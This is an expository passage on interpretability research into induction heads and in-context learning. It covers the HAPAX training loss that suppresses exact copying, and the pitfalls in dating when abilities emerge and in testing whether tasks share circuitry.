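Şahin, Feucht and colleagues ran this test on billion-parameter language models in *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025), which they revised in 2026 as *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. Their method, HAPAX, keeps the training text unchanged but does not count tokens that exact copying would predict correctly toward the training loss. It is named after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

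### The HAPAX loss

In ordinary training, every predicted token counts towards the loss. HAPAX skips ("masks") any token that completes a pair of neighbouring tokens already seen in the same stretch of text. The loss skips position *j* if, for some earlier position *i*,

(*x*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ) = (*x*ⱼ₋₁, *x*ⱼ).

If *U* is the set of positions that remain, the loss is

loss = −(1/|*U*|) × Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ given the earlier tokens), summed over *t* in *U*.

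Take the text "blue cup red pen blue cup green pen blue". The first four tokens all count, and the rule treats the other five as follows:

| Position | Token | Pair it completes | What an induction head would predict | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | blue | pen blue (new) | Nothing, as "pen" is new | Yes |
| 6 | cup | blue cup (seen before) | "cup" | No |
| 7 | green | cup green (new) | "red" | Yes |
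| 8 | pen | green pen (new) | Nothing, as "green" is new | Yes |
| 9 | blue | pen blue (seen before) | "blue" | No |

The second "pen" counts toward the loss, even though the word has occurred before, because an induction head could not have predicted it. When a longer passage repeats, the loss excludes every token in the repeat except the first. The excluded tokens remain in the model's input, so it can still use them to predict other tokens.

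At position 7, an induction head would wrongly predict "red", and this prediction counts toward the loss. HAPAX excludes cases where exact induction is right from the loss but keeps those where it is wrong. This removes the model's reason to copy and also gives it a reason to avoid copying.

Şahin and colleagues had first tried to suppress the heads directly by adding their prefix-matching scores, calculated on strings of random tokens, to the loss as a penalty. The model stopped showing the prefix-matching pattern on such strings but still copied in ordinary text. When they calculated the penalty on the training text instead, the scores fell everywhere, but the model could still repeat random tokens because its heads read the information from a neighbouring position.

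They also tried resetting a head's weights to random values whenever its score exceeded 0.3. A model with 160 million parameters then formed three times as many induction heads as usual, because copying still improved its predictions.

### The models and their ability to copy

The main experiment used Pythia's architecture, settings and training text. The researchers trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model for 19,900 steps, or 41.7 billion tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. HAPAX skipped 31.7% of the tokens.

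They also trained a stricter version, Thresholded-HAPAX. "National" with a space before it and "National" without one are different tokens, but the model represents them with similar vectors (a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same direction). Copying one in place of the other could therefore still help a head predict the next token. The stricter version skips a token if both tokens in its pair have a similarity above 0.3 to those of an earlier pair, which removes 52.5% of the tokens. As a control, they trained another model with tokens skipped at random.

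In the copying test, the models received 25 random tokens followed by the same tokens again without the last one. At step 5,000, the ordinary model and the randomly masked one both predicted the missing token about 94% of the time, while HAPAX did so 13% of the time. Training on fewer tokens therefore does not explain the loss of copying. At the end of training, HAPAX's accuracy was 66% below the ordinary model's, and the stricter version's was 89% below it. If the ordinary model was still near 94%, HAPAX had reached about 30%, so it must have learned some copying after step 5,000.

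Far fewer heads in the HAPAX model specialized in matching. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, and their scores typically spiked early and then declined. Only one head passed 80% in the HAPAX model, where scores rose gradually over about 1,800 steps. Six of the HAPAX model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the token to be copied, compared with two in the ordinary model.

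The HAPAX model also became worse at repeating passages of ordinary text as training continued. It apparently learned to avoid repetition, as expected, because its loss still penalizes mistaken copying.

Among the extractive tasks where HAPAX and the ordinary model differed by a statistically significant amount, HAPAX did worse on all but one, but the size of the decline varied. Accuracy at repeating the first of three words fell from 94.9% for the ordinary model to 19.1% for HAPAX. Accuracy at picking out a word by whether it named a colour or an animal fell only from 63.4% to 60.2%. Evidently, a task can have its answer in the prompt without depending much on exact copying.

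### Abstractive tasks with and without the target in the examples

The abstractive tests covered 34 tasks, including eight that involve translating words into English, with five examples per prompt. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and HAPAX 19.5%. HAPAX did better on 13 of the 22 tasks where the two models differed significantly.

However, as with Yin and Steinhardt's news topics, the right answer to a supposedly abstractive task can appear in the examples. Şahin and colleagues therefore added a target-excluded test, in which none of the examples has the same answer as the question. These are the accuracies in both tests:

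| Tasks (number) | Ordinary, standard | HAPAX, standard | Ordinary, target excluded | HAPAX, target excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitalization (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms, synonyms and antonyms (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts and sequences (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| News topics, sentiment and common-sense questions (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
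| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Excluding the target reduced the ordinary model's accuracy on news topics from 32.7% to 0.3%, so nearly all of its success had come from repeating a label from the examples. The three tasks in the last group also account for HAPAX's entire deficit in the standard test. On the other 31 tasks, HAPAX averages 20.4% and the ordinary model 18.8%.

But the target-excluded test favours HAPAX. In a few-shot prompt, each answer typically follows the same separator, such as a colon. The HAPAX loss counts the token after a colon only if that token has not already followed a colon in the same text, so the model learns to avoid earlier answers. In this test, the earlier answers are always wrong for the question.

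The sentiment task has only two labels, so when the target is excluded, all five examples carry the wrong label. A model can then do well by choosing whichever label is missing. A HAPAX model with 2.8 billion parameters scored 86.7% on this version but only 28.8% on the standard one, where guessing between the labels would give about 50%. A model that mainly judged the sentiment of the text would have done about equally well on both. The 7-percentage-point difference across all 34 tasks therefore probably overstates HAPAX's advantage.

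The more informative tasks are those where excluding the target changes little. HAPAX formed past tenses correctly on 78.2% of prompts, compared with 55.3% for the ordinary model, and named the correct capital on 42.3%, compared with 29.6%. Some of this gain may come from fewer mistaken copies rather than better knowledge of the answers. Either way, the model still learned these tasks when exact copying was weakened.

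The two models with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 52.4 billion tokens, gave similar results. HAPAX scored 25.2% on the standard test, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary model. With the target excluded, HAPAX scored 30.3% and the ordinary model scored 18.4%.

Thresholded-HAPAX did much worse overall, scoring 10.9% in the standard test. It learned from less than half of the tokens, so the decline could come from weaker copying or simply from less training. The random-masking control can't separate these explanations because it ended at step 5,000. Still, Thresholded-HAPAX named capitals correctly on 29.1% of prompts, almost the same as the ordinary model, although it could hardly repeat random tokens. This suggests that naming capitals from examples doesn't require a strong ability to copy.

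### When the abilities appeared

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that target-excluded accuracy began to rise at similar times in the ordinary and HAPAX models, so the lack of a burst in the HAPAX models did not delay this rise.

Two further pairs of training runs with different random seeds gave the same result. In both pairs, target-excluded accuracy stayed below 3% until step 3,000, then rose at the same time in the HAPAX and ordinary models. By that step, both kinds of model had processed about 6.3 billion tokens of text, but the HAPAX loss skipped 31.7% of them, so the HAPAX models had been trained to predict only about 4.3 billion.

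In the ordinary models of those pairs, the token-loss difference peaked at step 1,600, about 1,400 steps before abstractive accuracy began to rise. Abstractive accuracy began to rise at about the same time in the HAPAX models, which did not have the early peak, so the timing must have depended on something other than building new abilities on top of induction. The models may have needed to learn more facts and word forms first, or to develop the heads that identify a task from examples.

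Function vector (FV) heads and concept induction heads also formed under HAPAX. Concept-copying scores were similar to those in the ordinary model, and removing FV heads reduced abstractive accuracy more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. These results make it less likely that FV heads must begin as strong induction heads, although some could still have begun as weak ones.

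### What the token-loss difference measures

Copying affects the token-loss difference because repeated pairs become more common as a text gets longer. Let *q*₅₀ and *q*₅₀₀ be the shares of copyable tokens at positions 50 and 500. If a model learns to copy, and this lowers its loss by *g* on copyable tokens and changes nothing else, then

rise in token-loss difference = (*q*₅₀₀ − *q*₅₀) × *g*.

For example, suppose 5% of tokens are copyable at position 50 and 30% at position 500, and copying lowers the loss on those tokens by 1. When a model learns only to copy, the measure then rises by 0.25, as much as Olsson and colleagues saw during the phase change.

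HAPAX separates the two empirically. In the extra runs, the ordinary models' token-loss difference rose to 0.45, then settled at about 0.42. The HAPAX models' difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning they predicted token 500 worse than token 50. By this measure, they had lost the ability to learn from context, but their abstractive accuracy was improving at the same time.

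A negative value makes sense for a model that has learned to avoid repetition, because more of the tokens at position 500 are repetitions. Şahin and colleagues therefore recalculated the measure using only texts in which exact copying could not predict either token. The ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared, and both models improved gradually, with no statistically significant difference between them.

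The tokens that the restricted measure counts at position 500 are probably rarer and harder to predict than those at position 50, because many common pairs have already occurred and no longer count as new. This is less of a problem when comparing two models on the same texts than when interpreting the size of the improvement.

The critique changes how to interpret an apparently opposite result. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated which pieces of training text most strengthened induction heads in Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. The most influential pieces were often highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code. They then retrained the models through the period when the heads form, either duplicating up to 10% of the text or excluding it from the weight updates.

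Duplicating influential text made induction heads form sooner, while ignoring it delayed or weakened them. Doing the same with random text had little effect. In-context learning changed along with the heads, which Chen and colleagues present as causal evidence for Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis. But they measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at token 500 with the average over the first 50 tokens, so they showed that repetitive text affects both induction heads and a measure that depends heavily on copying. They did not test whether performance on translation or any other abstractive task also changed.

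### Whether the burst or induction itself is unnecessary

HAPAX provides good evidence that a model can learn many abstractive tasks without a sudden burst of strong induction heads, but not that it can learn them without any induction. One head in the HAPAX model had a prefix-matching score near 100%, and the ten highest scores averaged 40%. The other nine must therefore have averaged about 33%, above the 0.3 cut-off that *What Survives the Reset* uses. The strongest head could also have formed before abstractive accuracy began to rise.

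The experiment also removed only one form of induction, if the term includes matching by similarity. The rule skips a token only when the same two tokens have occurred together before, so a head can still lower the HAPAX loss by matching "größte" with "largest" or by copying a word's meaning into another language.

Some exact matching probably remained because models need information about the previous token for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word. To test whether this information encourages induction, Şahin and colleagues took the output of one layer containing previous-token heads from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and patched it into the same model at step 0. The later layers still had their random starting weights.

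The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Both values are low, but the heads that responded most were among the five strongest prefix-matching heads in the trained ordinary model. Two of the three strongest in the trained HAPAX model, which had the same starting weights, also responded. Random differences in the starting weights therefore seem to make some heads more likely to become induction heads once a previous-token signal is available.

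Ordinary models may also use induction for tasks that they could have learned without it. Removing two previous-token heads reduced the ordinary model's few-shot accuracy almost to zero, whereas the HAPAX model lost less accuracy and the stricter version lost even less. Separately, Sabry and Belz removed the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer of a one-billion-parameter model trained on natural text. Its accuracy on short few-shot tasks fell by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% when they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads.

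Those tasks included choosing a word from the prompt, and Sabry and Belz did not spare heads that also had high function vector scores, so the result does not show how much abstractive tasks depend on induction. But together with HAPAX, it suggests that training can produce similar few-shot abilities in more than one way.

Early induction can also help a model at first without being essential to what it learns later. *What Survives the Reset* describes models that were first trained on natural text before their main training. After another 10 million words, their perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) was 45% lower than that of models that started with random weights, but after 300 million words it was only 1% lower. Transplanting one induction circuit into a model with random weights gave it about 80% of the benefit of the early training, as measured at 30 million words.

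### How much the accuracy results can support

The translation results are particularly weak evidence because neither model translated well. The models averaged 4.3% and 6.1%, or about 42 and 60 correct words out of 981 per language. These scores are low partly because only one English word is accepted for each answer. In a sample prompt, the accepted translations of the French words "argile" and "abus" are "mud" and "maltreatment", so a model that answered "clay" or "abuse" would be marked wrong.

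Even so, HAPAX produced more accepted translations from Chinese (6.8% against 4.1%) and Japanese (2.3% against 0.4%), where copying the source word would rarely help. In the larger pair, average translation accuracy was 13.3% for HAPAX and 9.6% for the ordinary model. These results make it unlikely that translating single words requires strong exact copying. They can't show when reliable translation begins, because none of these models translated reliably.

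The main accuracy figures also come from one training run of each kind. Their error margins, about half a percentage point on the overall average, reflect the number of test questions and not the variation between runs, so another seed could easily change a difference as small as 19.5% against 20.6%. With additional seeds, the HAPAX models again had fewer strong matching heads, with one and two above 80% compared with eight and nine in the ordinary models. These runs used different hardware and number formats, so they were not exact repetitions. The agreement on onset is still reassuring, and accuracy was also preserved in the larger models, so that result was not peculiar to one run.

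### Changing the timing by reweighting the data

HAPAX only reduces the incentive to copy. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) both increased and decreased it in a much smaller model, an attention-only transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads each. They use "patterning" to mean working out which changes to the training data will produce a chosen internal structure.

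Wang and Murfet began with a trained model and estimated each head's "susceptibility" to a token, which is how the head would respond if that token counted slightly more in training. The model has 16 heads, so each token in the training text has 16 susceptibilities. They then combined the 16 numbers into one score, *v*, using a pattern of variation that earlier work had linked to the induction circuit. Tokens that repeat an earlier sequence tend to have a strongly negative *v*.

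They then trained new models with a different weight for each token's loss. Tokens with *v* above 0 kept a weight of 1, and tokens with *v* below −2 got a weight *a*. Between these limits, the weight was

*w* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × (*v* + 2)/2.

With *a* = 4, for instance, a token with *v* = −1 counts 2.5 times as much as usual. The researchers trained four models at each of four settings:

| Weight *a* on strongly induction-related tokens | Effect on induction heads |
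|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed |
| 1 (ordinary training) | Usually one, sometimes two |
| 2 | Formed earlier, with stronger prefix matching |
| 4 | Formed earlier, with stronger prefix matching; often three |

This is strong evidence that the timing of induction heads depends on how much the data reward copying, since only the weights on the tokens changed. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern, which may explain why induction almost disappeared in these models but not in HAPAX, where previous-token heads had other uses. The intervention was not perfectly specific, because removing the weight on induction-related tokens also changed how the models responded to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets.

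Wang and Murfet did not test few-shot tasks, and their two-layer model would probably fail most of them. Applying the same range of weights to a model that can name capitals and translate would be a stronger test than HAPAX alone. If abstractive abilities appeared at the same time whether induction heads formed early, late or not at all, neither the burst nor exact induction could be setting their timing. If the abilities appeared at the same time at every weight that still produced induction heads, but failed at weights that produced none, they would require at least a weak induction circuit.

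## How the lag depends on measures of onset and of shared circuitry

Varying the reward for copying to see when other abilities appear would require measuring each ability's onset and testing whether the abilities use the same heads. Every lag in the earlier cases depends on these two measurements, and either can be misleading. The threshold used to define onset can create, hide or reverse a lag, and two abilities can depend on the same parts of a model for reasons that have little to do with how it solves either task.

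### The threshold for success

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured when models from the Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360 families learned each of 91 tasks. They counted a task as learned once the share of exactly correct answers passed a threshold. Fifty-three of the tasks were simple, such as copying a string or translating a word. The other 38 were composites, such as translating a word and putting the result in capitals.

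Copying came first, along with simple questions about what a pronoun refers to. Changing the case of letters came next, then forming plurals and "-ing" forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Most composites and the harder reasoning tasks came last or never. Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by onset in each model and calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With the onset threshold set at 80% correct, the correlation averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and never fell below 0.64.

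The agreement was much weaker when the threshold depended on each model's best score on the task:

| Criterion for onset | Mean correlation between models |
|---|---|
| 50% correct | 0.86 |
| 80% correct at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 |

For Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-2-13B, changing the criterion from 50% correct to half of the best score lowered the correlation from 0.72 to 0.09.

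An invented example shows how two abilities can swap places. Suppose a model translates some words early because they are the same in both languages, then improves slowly, while its copying of long strings starts badly and improves fast:

| Training tokens | Copying | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10% | 20% |
| 20 billion | 30% | 28% |
| 30 billion | 60% | 36% |
| 40 billion | 85% | 50% |
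| 50 billion (end) | 96% | 56% |

If an ability starts when its score reaches 50%, copying starts at 30 billion tokens and translation at 40 billion. With a threshold of 20%, translation starts first, at 10 billion tokens, and copying starts at 20 billion. With a threshold of 80%, translation never starts. If each threshold is half of the ability's best score, the thresholds are 48% for copying and 28% for translation, and translation starts first, at 20 billion tokens, with copying at 30 billion.

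Liu and colleagues prefer fixed thresholds because a model whose best score is poor can reach half of that score long before it can do the task. That is a good reason, but some tasks never reach a fixed threshold and so have no measured onset. Liu and colleagues tied all of these tasks for last place in the ranking. Two models that fail the same hard tasks therefore have the same tasks at the end of their rankings, and some of the correlation of 0.81 reflects which tasks the models learn at all.

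Composites appeared after both their components in 54 of 76 cases, before one component in 19, and before both in three. All three involved finding a first letter, and the order may have reversed because the simple test uses a phrase, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use a single word.

The expected order is also weaker evidence for a composition of subcircuits than it looks. If a model forms plurals correctly 85% of the time and capitalizes correctly 85% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will do both correctly only 72% of the time. The model then passes the 80% threshold on both components but misses it on the composite, even if it needs no further part, a pattern Brainerd would have called a measurement sequence.

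Small tests add noise to measures of onset. Liu and colleagues tested copying on 20 strings, and a model with a true accuracy of 70% would score above 80% on such a test about one time in nine. Requiring success at three checkpoints in a row guards against such lucky scores, and the order of tasks held up reasonably well under that rule.

Lags also need careful interpretation when abilities are measured against different thresholds. When Yang and colleagues dated the steps towards combining two definitions, they set a much higher threshold for starting the answer than for writing the correct form. A common threshold would have made the lag between these two steps longer, so their choice of thresholds does not explain the lag.

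### Gaps between checkpoints

A checkpoint series shows only that an onset lies somewhere between a failure and the next success. Suppose a component fails its criterion at *a*₀ tokens and passes at *a*₁, and an ability fails at *b*₀ and passes at *b*₁. The true lag then lies between

*b*₀ − *a*₁ and *b*₁ − *a*₀.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads and attention sinks across about ten checkpoints of each of three models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Attention sinks are heads that attend mainly to the first token. OLMoE has seven billion parameters but uses about one billion for each token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended at least 50 times as much to the token that induction would predict as to a typical other token.

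In OLMo 1B, three heads met this criterion at 23 billion tokens but not at 10 billion. Sinks made up at least half of all heads at 264 billion tokens but not at 117 billion. The lag was therefore between 94 and 254 billion tokens. Xu reports that sinks took 11.5 times as many tokens as induction heads, but the checkpoints are consistent with any ratio from about 5 to 26.

In Pythia 1B, the induction heads and the first sinks both appeared between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. Xu attributes this apparent coincidence to the checkpoints, which are too far apart to show whether one came before the other. OLMoE already had induction heads at its first public checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, so they formed at or before that point.

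Attention becomes more concentrated both when induction heads form and when attention sinks spread. A researcher who assumed OLMo 1B went through only one such change, and dated it by how sharply heads focus, would probably pick the interval in which sinks rose from 7% to 70% of heads, well after induction heads had formed. Sorting heads by their strongest attention pattern causes a related problem, because it classifies a head as a sink even if the head also has a weaker but useful induction pattern. Xu therefore tested every head for induction separately.

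The date assigned to an induction head also depends on the cut-off ratio used to identify it. The strongest induction head in Pythia 1B had a ratio of about 4 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at 6.3 billion. This head would date to the earlier checkpoint under a cut-off of 3, but it dates to the later one under Xu's cut-off of 50.

Liu and colleagues sampled about twenty checkpoints per model, covering at most the first trillion tokens. They give the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, though twenty checkpoints spread evenly over a full trillion would be 50 billion apart. Either spacing is fine enough to show that copying comes long before multi-step arithmetic, but too coarse to reveal the lag of about 1.5 billion tokens that Körner, Matveev and colleagues found between copying and translation.

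### Abrupt onsets and the choice of metric

Researchers often take a sudden onset as a sign that a new component has formed, but it may also result from their choice of metric. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed this explanation for abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models, and it applies equally to a single model during training.

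When an answer counts only if every token is right, steady improvement on each token looks like a late jump in accuracy on whole answers. If a model's accuracy on each token rises steadily from 50% to 90% and errors are independent, its accuracy on ten-token answers rises from 0.1% to 35%. Most of that rise comes near the end.

The same arithmetic can produce a lag. A model reaches 50% accuracy on one-token answers when it gets half of its tokens right, but on ten-token answers only when it gets 93% right. A study that compared copying single tokens with translating long phrases would find different onsets even if both abilities used one mechanism and their per-token accuracy improved at the same rate.

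Later work has found abrupt changes that this argument does not cover. Baherwani and colleagues found that both the probability and the rank of a single token jumped. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) measured how much more probability a model assigned to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. For most grammatical rules, this margin rose over the same stretch of training as accuracy. Meanwhile, the overall training loss fell smoothly, and different rules improved at different checkpoints. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time.

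According to a reply to Schaeffer and colleagues described in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), some abilities appear once a model's pretraining loss falls below a certain level, whether or not the metric is continuous. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that metrics explain some but not all reported jumps, and leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the model's mechanisms.

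A continuous measure therefore helps rule out an artificial jump, but dating the onset still requires a threshold. The measure also can't show how the model reached the right answer, so Şahin and colleagues needed the target-excluded test to separate abstractive success from repeated labels.

### Overlap, necessity and specificity

Even when we know when two abilities emerged, the lag between them is a décalage only if they share a mechanism. Researchers use three different tests for a shared mechanism, and a pair of tasks can pass one and fail another.

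| Test | What researchers compare | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The parts they identified for each task | The two lists have many parts in common |
| Necessity | Damage from removing those parts and from removing as many others | The task depends on those parts |
| Specificity | Damage to a task from removing its own parts and from removing another task's | The parts matter to this task in particular |

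*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gave early evidence that different tasks share circuitry. It compared the circuits that GPT-2 Medium uses for indirect object identification and for a task about the colours of objects. About 78% of the attention heads in the circuits were common to both tasks, and interventions suggested that the two circuits followed largely the same process. The researchers took this as support for the view that models reuse general-purpose components across tasks.

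Li and Subramani (2026) object in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that two circuits may share a part because every task needs it. They studied six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. For each example, they estimated how much patching each attention head or MLP would change the answer, and kept the 10% with the largest estimated effects. A task's common circuit was the set of parts kept for at least half of its examples.

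Their "reuse" score is easy to misread. If *S* is the task's common circuit and *C*ᵢ is the set of parts selected for example *i*, then

reuse = average over examples of |*S* ∩ *C*ᵢ| / |*C*ᵢ|.

If nine of the ten parts selected for an addition problem belong to the common circuit for addition, that problem scores 90%. The score measures consistency within one task, so a model with entirely separate circuits for copying and translation could score 100% on each.

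For necessity, Li and Subramani removed the common circuit and, as a control, an equal number of other parts of the same types:

necessity = (accuracy without the control parts − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy.

If accuracy were 90% with the model intact, 65% after removing the control parts and 20% after removing the circuit, necessity would be 0.5. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average accuracy it loses when each other task's circuit is removed in turn.

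They repeated the whole procedure with individual neurons inside the MLPs. These are the results for their main method of selecting parts:

| Measure | Attention heads and whole MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse within a task (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Specificity gap (mean) | 0.7 percentage points | 29.4 percentage points |

Removing the circuit for addition typically hurt addition about as much as removing the circuit for an unrelated task did. The circuits made of heads and MLPs were necessary for their tasks but hardly specific to them. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred from one example to the next. Li and Subramani removed parts by setting their outputs to zero, and replacing the outputs with averages gave much the same results.

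The 17 parts common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B suggest why. Fourteen were MLPs, which probably do general work that most predictions need. Only three were attention heads. One was an attention sink, and the other two attended to whichever words were relevant to the task.

A wrongly credited ability is predicted to survive the removal of the shared parts, but it may not if those parts also do general work. Both abilities will then fail, and the attribution will look correct. Removing random parts for comparison is not an adequate control, because general-purpose parts matter more than random ones to almost any task. A better control is to remove the shared parts and test the model on a task that nobody thinks uses induction.

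Feucht and colleagues' double dissociation comes closer to what is needed because they compared the damage across tasks. Ablation with exclusion keeps two groups of heads from overlapping but does not by itself show how the damage differs between tasks.

Measurements of circuit overlap need a similar control. Under Li and Subramani's main method, the circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, measured as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either. For circuits of equal size, that means about 72% of each circuit is shared. Random circuits of this size would have an overlap of about 0.05. Overlap well above chance is therefore normal even for unrelated tasks, but Baherwani and colleagues used chance as their only baseline for the overlap between samples of one copying task. Their circuits contained only attention heads, though, so 0.56 is not a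 direct benchmark for them.

The overlap between circuits can depend more on the method used to select their parts than on the task. When Li and Subramani used a second method on the same task, its circuit had an overlap of 0.23 with the first method's circuit, lower than the overlap between the first method's circuits for different tasks.

A shared answer format can also be mistaken for a shared mechanism. The second method found especially high overlap among the three multiple-choice tasks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that a symbolic task and one in ordinary language use some of the same parts of the model, but both tasks had yes-or-no answers. The shared parts may weigh evidence, or they may only help produce a yes or a no. The same problem arises in few-shot copying and classification when every answer follows a colon or an arrow.

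Circuits may still contain parts specific to one task. When Li and Subramani removed only the parts of the addition circuit that were absent from another task's circuit, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and about 25% on the other tasks. In some models, the circuits also consisted largely of MLPs, so the lack of specificity may not extend to a small, carefully chosen group of induction heads.

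### Circuits that change during training

Most tests of shared circuitry use a fully trained model, but a lag occurs during training. Li and Subramani also examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, using a stricter definition of the common circuit that included only parts selected for at least 95% of examples. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, and most of the later decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens.

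The score compares examples of the same task, so declining reuse means that the model came to handle different addition problems, for instance, with more varied parts. It can't show that the model starts with one shared circuit and later splits it into specialized ones. Li and Subramani did not report how specific the circuits were at these checkpoints.

Necessity was also hard to interpret, because the model stayed near chance on addition and the multiple-choice tasks for most of training and so had little accuracy to lose. Its accuracy rose sharply only in a last phase on selected text, from 2% to 37% on addition and from 38% to 98% on a multiple-choice question about colours. The result was clearest for indirect object identification, where the larger circuit, built from the top 30% of parts, had a necessity of 0.5 to 0.7 from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main training phase, but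 only about 0.1 after the last phase.

The same problem arises when researchers test whether a later ability depends on induction heads before its onset. If accuracy is already zero, ablating the heads can't lower it, so the result doesn't show whether they matter. The margin between the right answer and its competitors is more useful because it can fall even when the model is already wrong.

The parts that carry out an ability can also change after its onset. Xu found that, in each model, the first heads to pass the induction test overlapped by only about a third with those that passed it at the end of training. In OLMo 1B, this was because more heads passed the test later, while all the early ones continued to pass. In the other two models, strong early heads lost the induction pattern altogether.

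Xu tested whether the heads that lost the pattern still affected accuracy. Three early induction heads in Pythia 1B became attention sinks. Removing them soon after they formed lowered accuracy on an artificial induction task by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training did no harm. One head in OLMoE instead came to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token, which can help other heads perform induction. Its induction ratio fell from 156 to 1, yet removing it from the final model still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large loss for a model that got only about 4% or 5% of these predictions right.

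A study of the finished Pythia model could therefore find that translation does not need its induction heads, even if the heads that first learned to copy helped translation develop before becoming sinks. Conversely, a researcher who removed every head with a high induction score would leave the OLMoE head in place and might wrongly conclude that an ability survives without induction. Xu studied only one training run of each model, so these histories can't show how common such cases are.

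### Similar representations and similar learning curves

Liu and colleagues looked for shared structure less directly. They represented each task by a vector taken from prompts the model answered correctly. They then combined the learning curves of other tasks, relying most on those with similar vectors, to try to predict how accuracy on a composite task would change during training. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model.

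They call these function vectors, but in every model except OLMo-2-13B they used the model's whole internal state at the last token, not the output of selected heads. That state combines contributions from every earlier head and MLP, so it may encode the answer's language and capitalization as well as the operation the task needs.

The correlation also overstates how well the method predicts an onset. A predicted curve of 10%, 20% and 30% correlates perfectly with an actual curve of 30%, 60% and 90%, but only the actual curve reaches 50%. The predictions for composite tasks also relied partly on other composite tasks. When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks, the average error in OLMo-2-7B rose from about 7 to 21 percentage points. A good prediction for translating French into English in capital letters may therefore depend heavily on the curve for the same task from Spanish.

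The results show that tasks with similar internal states tend to improve together, which could be useful for monitoring a training run, but they don't show that these tasks share a mechanism. Different groups of heads can write similar information into the same state. Two tasks can also improve together because both need the same vocabulary, or because both become useful for predicting the training text at about the same time.

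Two tasks could have quite different vectors even if they share an induction head. The head performs the same operation when it copies "cup" in one prompt and "Paris" in another, but its outputs differ because the words are different. To find out whether two tasks share a head, researchers have to intervene on it and measure the effect on both tasks.
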